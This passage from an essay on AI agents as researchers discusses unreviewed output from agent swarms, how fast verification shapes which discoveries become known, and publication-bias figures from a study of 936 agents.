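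Sometimes even the developers don't know how many failures there were. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science without giving them any scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take months. They released the unedited output, so other people can at least count the failures.

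How hard a result is to check also affects which successes become known. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most recent AI discoveries have come in fields where verification is relatively fast, such as mathematics. A computer can check a formal proof in full, but a phage experiment is slow and answers only part of the question. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back as "still often anecdotal".

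The study of 936 agents comes closest to a full count because its archive includes every manuscript. Only 22.6 per cent of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis, compared with the 92 per cent that Chauhan gives for published psychology. Negative results earned the same credit as positive ones in the agents' community and were cited just as often. But the 22.6 per cent figure is based on the agents' own tests, and nobody has independently repeated all the experiments to find out how many of the results, positive or negative, were correct.
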